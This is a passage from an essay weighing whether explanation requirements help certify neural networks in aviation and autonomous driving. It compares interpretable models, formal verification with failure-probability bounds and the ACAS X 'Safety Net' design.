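Assessors can check an explanation against physics, which is independent of the network. This is an advantage over most tests of explanations. However, if a predicted airflow violates the conservation of mass, engineers can see this in the output without an explanation. An explanation that agrees with physics may also be wrong about how the network works, because the network may use a shortcut instead. Pedestrian detectors have no comparable law to check explanations against.

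The third part of the framework is doubtful for a different reason. The tests on simulated engines showed that explanations can differ between two networks trained on the same data, so inconsistent importance scores can mean that a problem has several good solutions rather than that a prediction is uncertain.

Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be illusory, and that regulators may not understand even a faithful one. They call for rigorous validation of explanations, but in this perspective piece they do not report a trial of the framework in certification. The separation theorem is a better argument for looking inside the network, but it does not justify requiring explanations, because new test conditions could also expose a hidden shortcut.

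EASA and most of the certification experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed see explanations as supporting evidence. This fits the experimental results, in which explanations sometimes expose faults but do not show that none remain. However, supporting evidence can be included without affecting any decision. A developer might submit 50 reassuring heatmaps when alarming ones would never have stopped the project. To prevent this, the developer and the assessor could agree beforehand which results would count against the network and what the developer would then have to do.

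Others would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cited by Vinuesa and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this view. Vinuesa and colleagues also describe techniques for building such models, such as sparse regression, which looks for the equation with the fewest terms that can describe a system. An assessor can inspect the equation directly, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent the model. This is a good option for a process plant with a few dozen sensors, and a developer should have to say why it would not work before choosing a deep network.

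Readable models are much harder to build for camera images, because nobody can write a short equation for a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Concept-based designs such as CW-Net are a compromise, but a concept's name can be misleading even when its value determines the decision. Zhao and colleagues mention another compromise: a simpler classifier that engineers can formally verify as safe takes over when the main network has low confidence. This helps only if the main network has low confidence when it is wrong. They also warn that a difficult input can make two supposedly independent channels fail at once.

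Zhao and colleagues build their safety case around the probability of failure and leave interpretability as a goal to be developed later. They start with formal verification, which can prove that a network's answer stays the same within a small distance of each tested input. If the verified regions cover all but a fraction ε of the inputs the system will encounter, the probability of failure is at most ε. The assessor has confidence θ in this bound, which is below 100% because the verification tool may have a bug or the correct answer may differ for a nearby input. As the system operates without failure, the assessor's confidence increases, starting from the worst case compatible with the initial belief. The operator can restrict the system at first and relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates, while monitors check that the assumptions still hold.

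Unlike explanations, this approach addresses the failure rate directly. But for camera images, the verified regions cover a tiny share of the possible inputs, so ε stays close to 1 and most of the evidence has to come from testing and operation. That evidence loses much of its value whenever the developer retrains the network or the conditions of use change.

Sometimes a neural network can be checked directly against every correct answer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that compress the huge tables of advice in ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Compression alone introduces errors, so researchers have proposed a "Safety Net", a hybrid design that can guarantee correct values because the original tables contain the right answer for every entry. With that guarantee,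 an explanation of the network would add almost nothing to the safety case.

A pedestrian detector has no such table, and its developer can test only a tiny part of what the car will meet. Explanations are more valuable there because they can suggest which untested conditions to examine. But a general requirement to explain the network would be premature. Werner and colleagues note that EASA does not specify the tools or methods for meeting its objectives, so each applicant would have to negotiate what counts as a sufficient explanation. It would be more practical to require explanations only where someone needs one to make a decision, such as a pilot deciding whether to accept a diversion airport. Elsewhere, explanation tools could be optional, and developers who use them could earn credit by showing how often the tools miss a fault.
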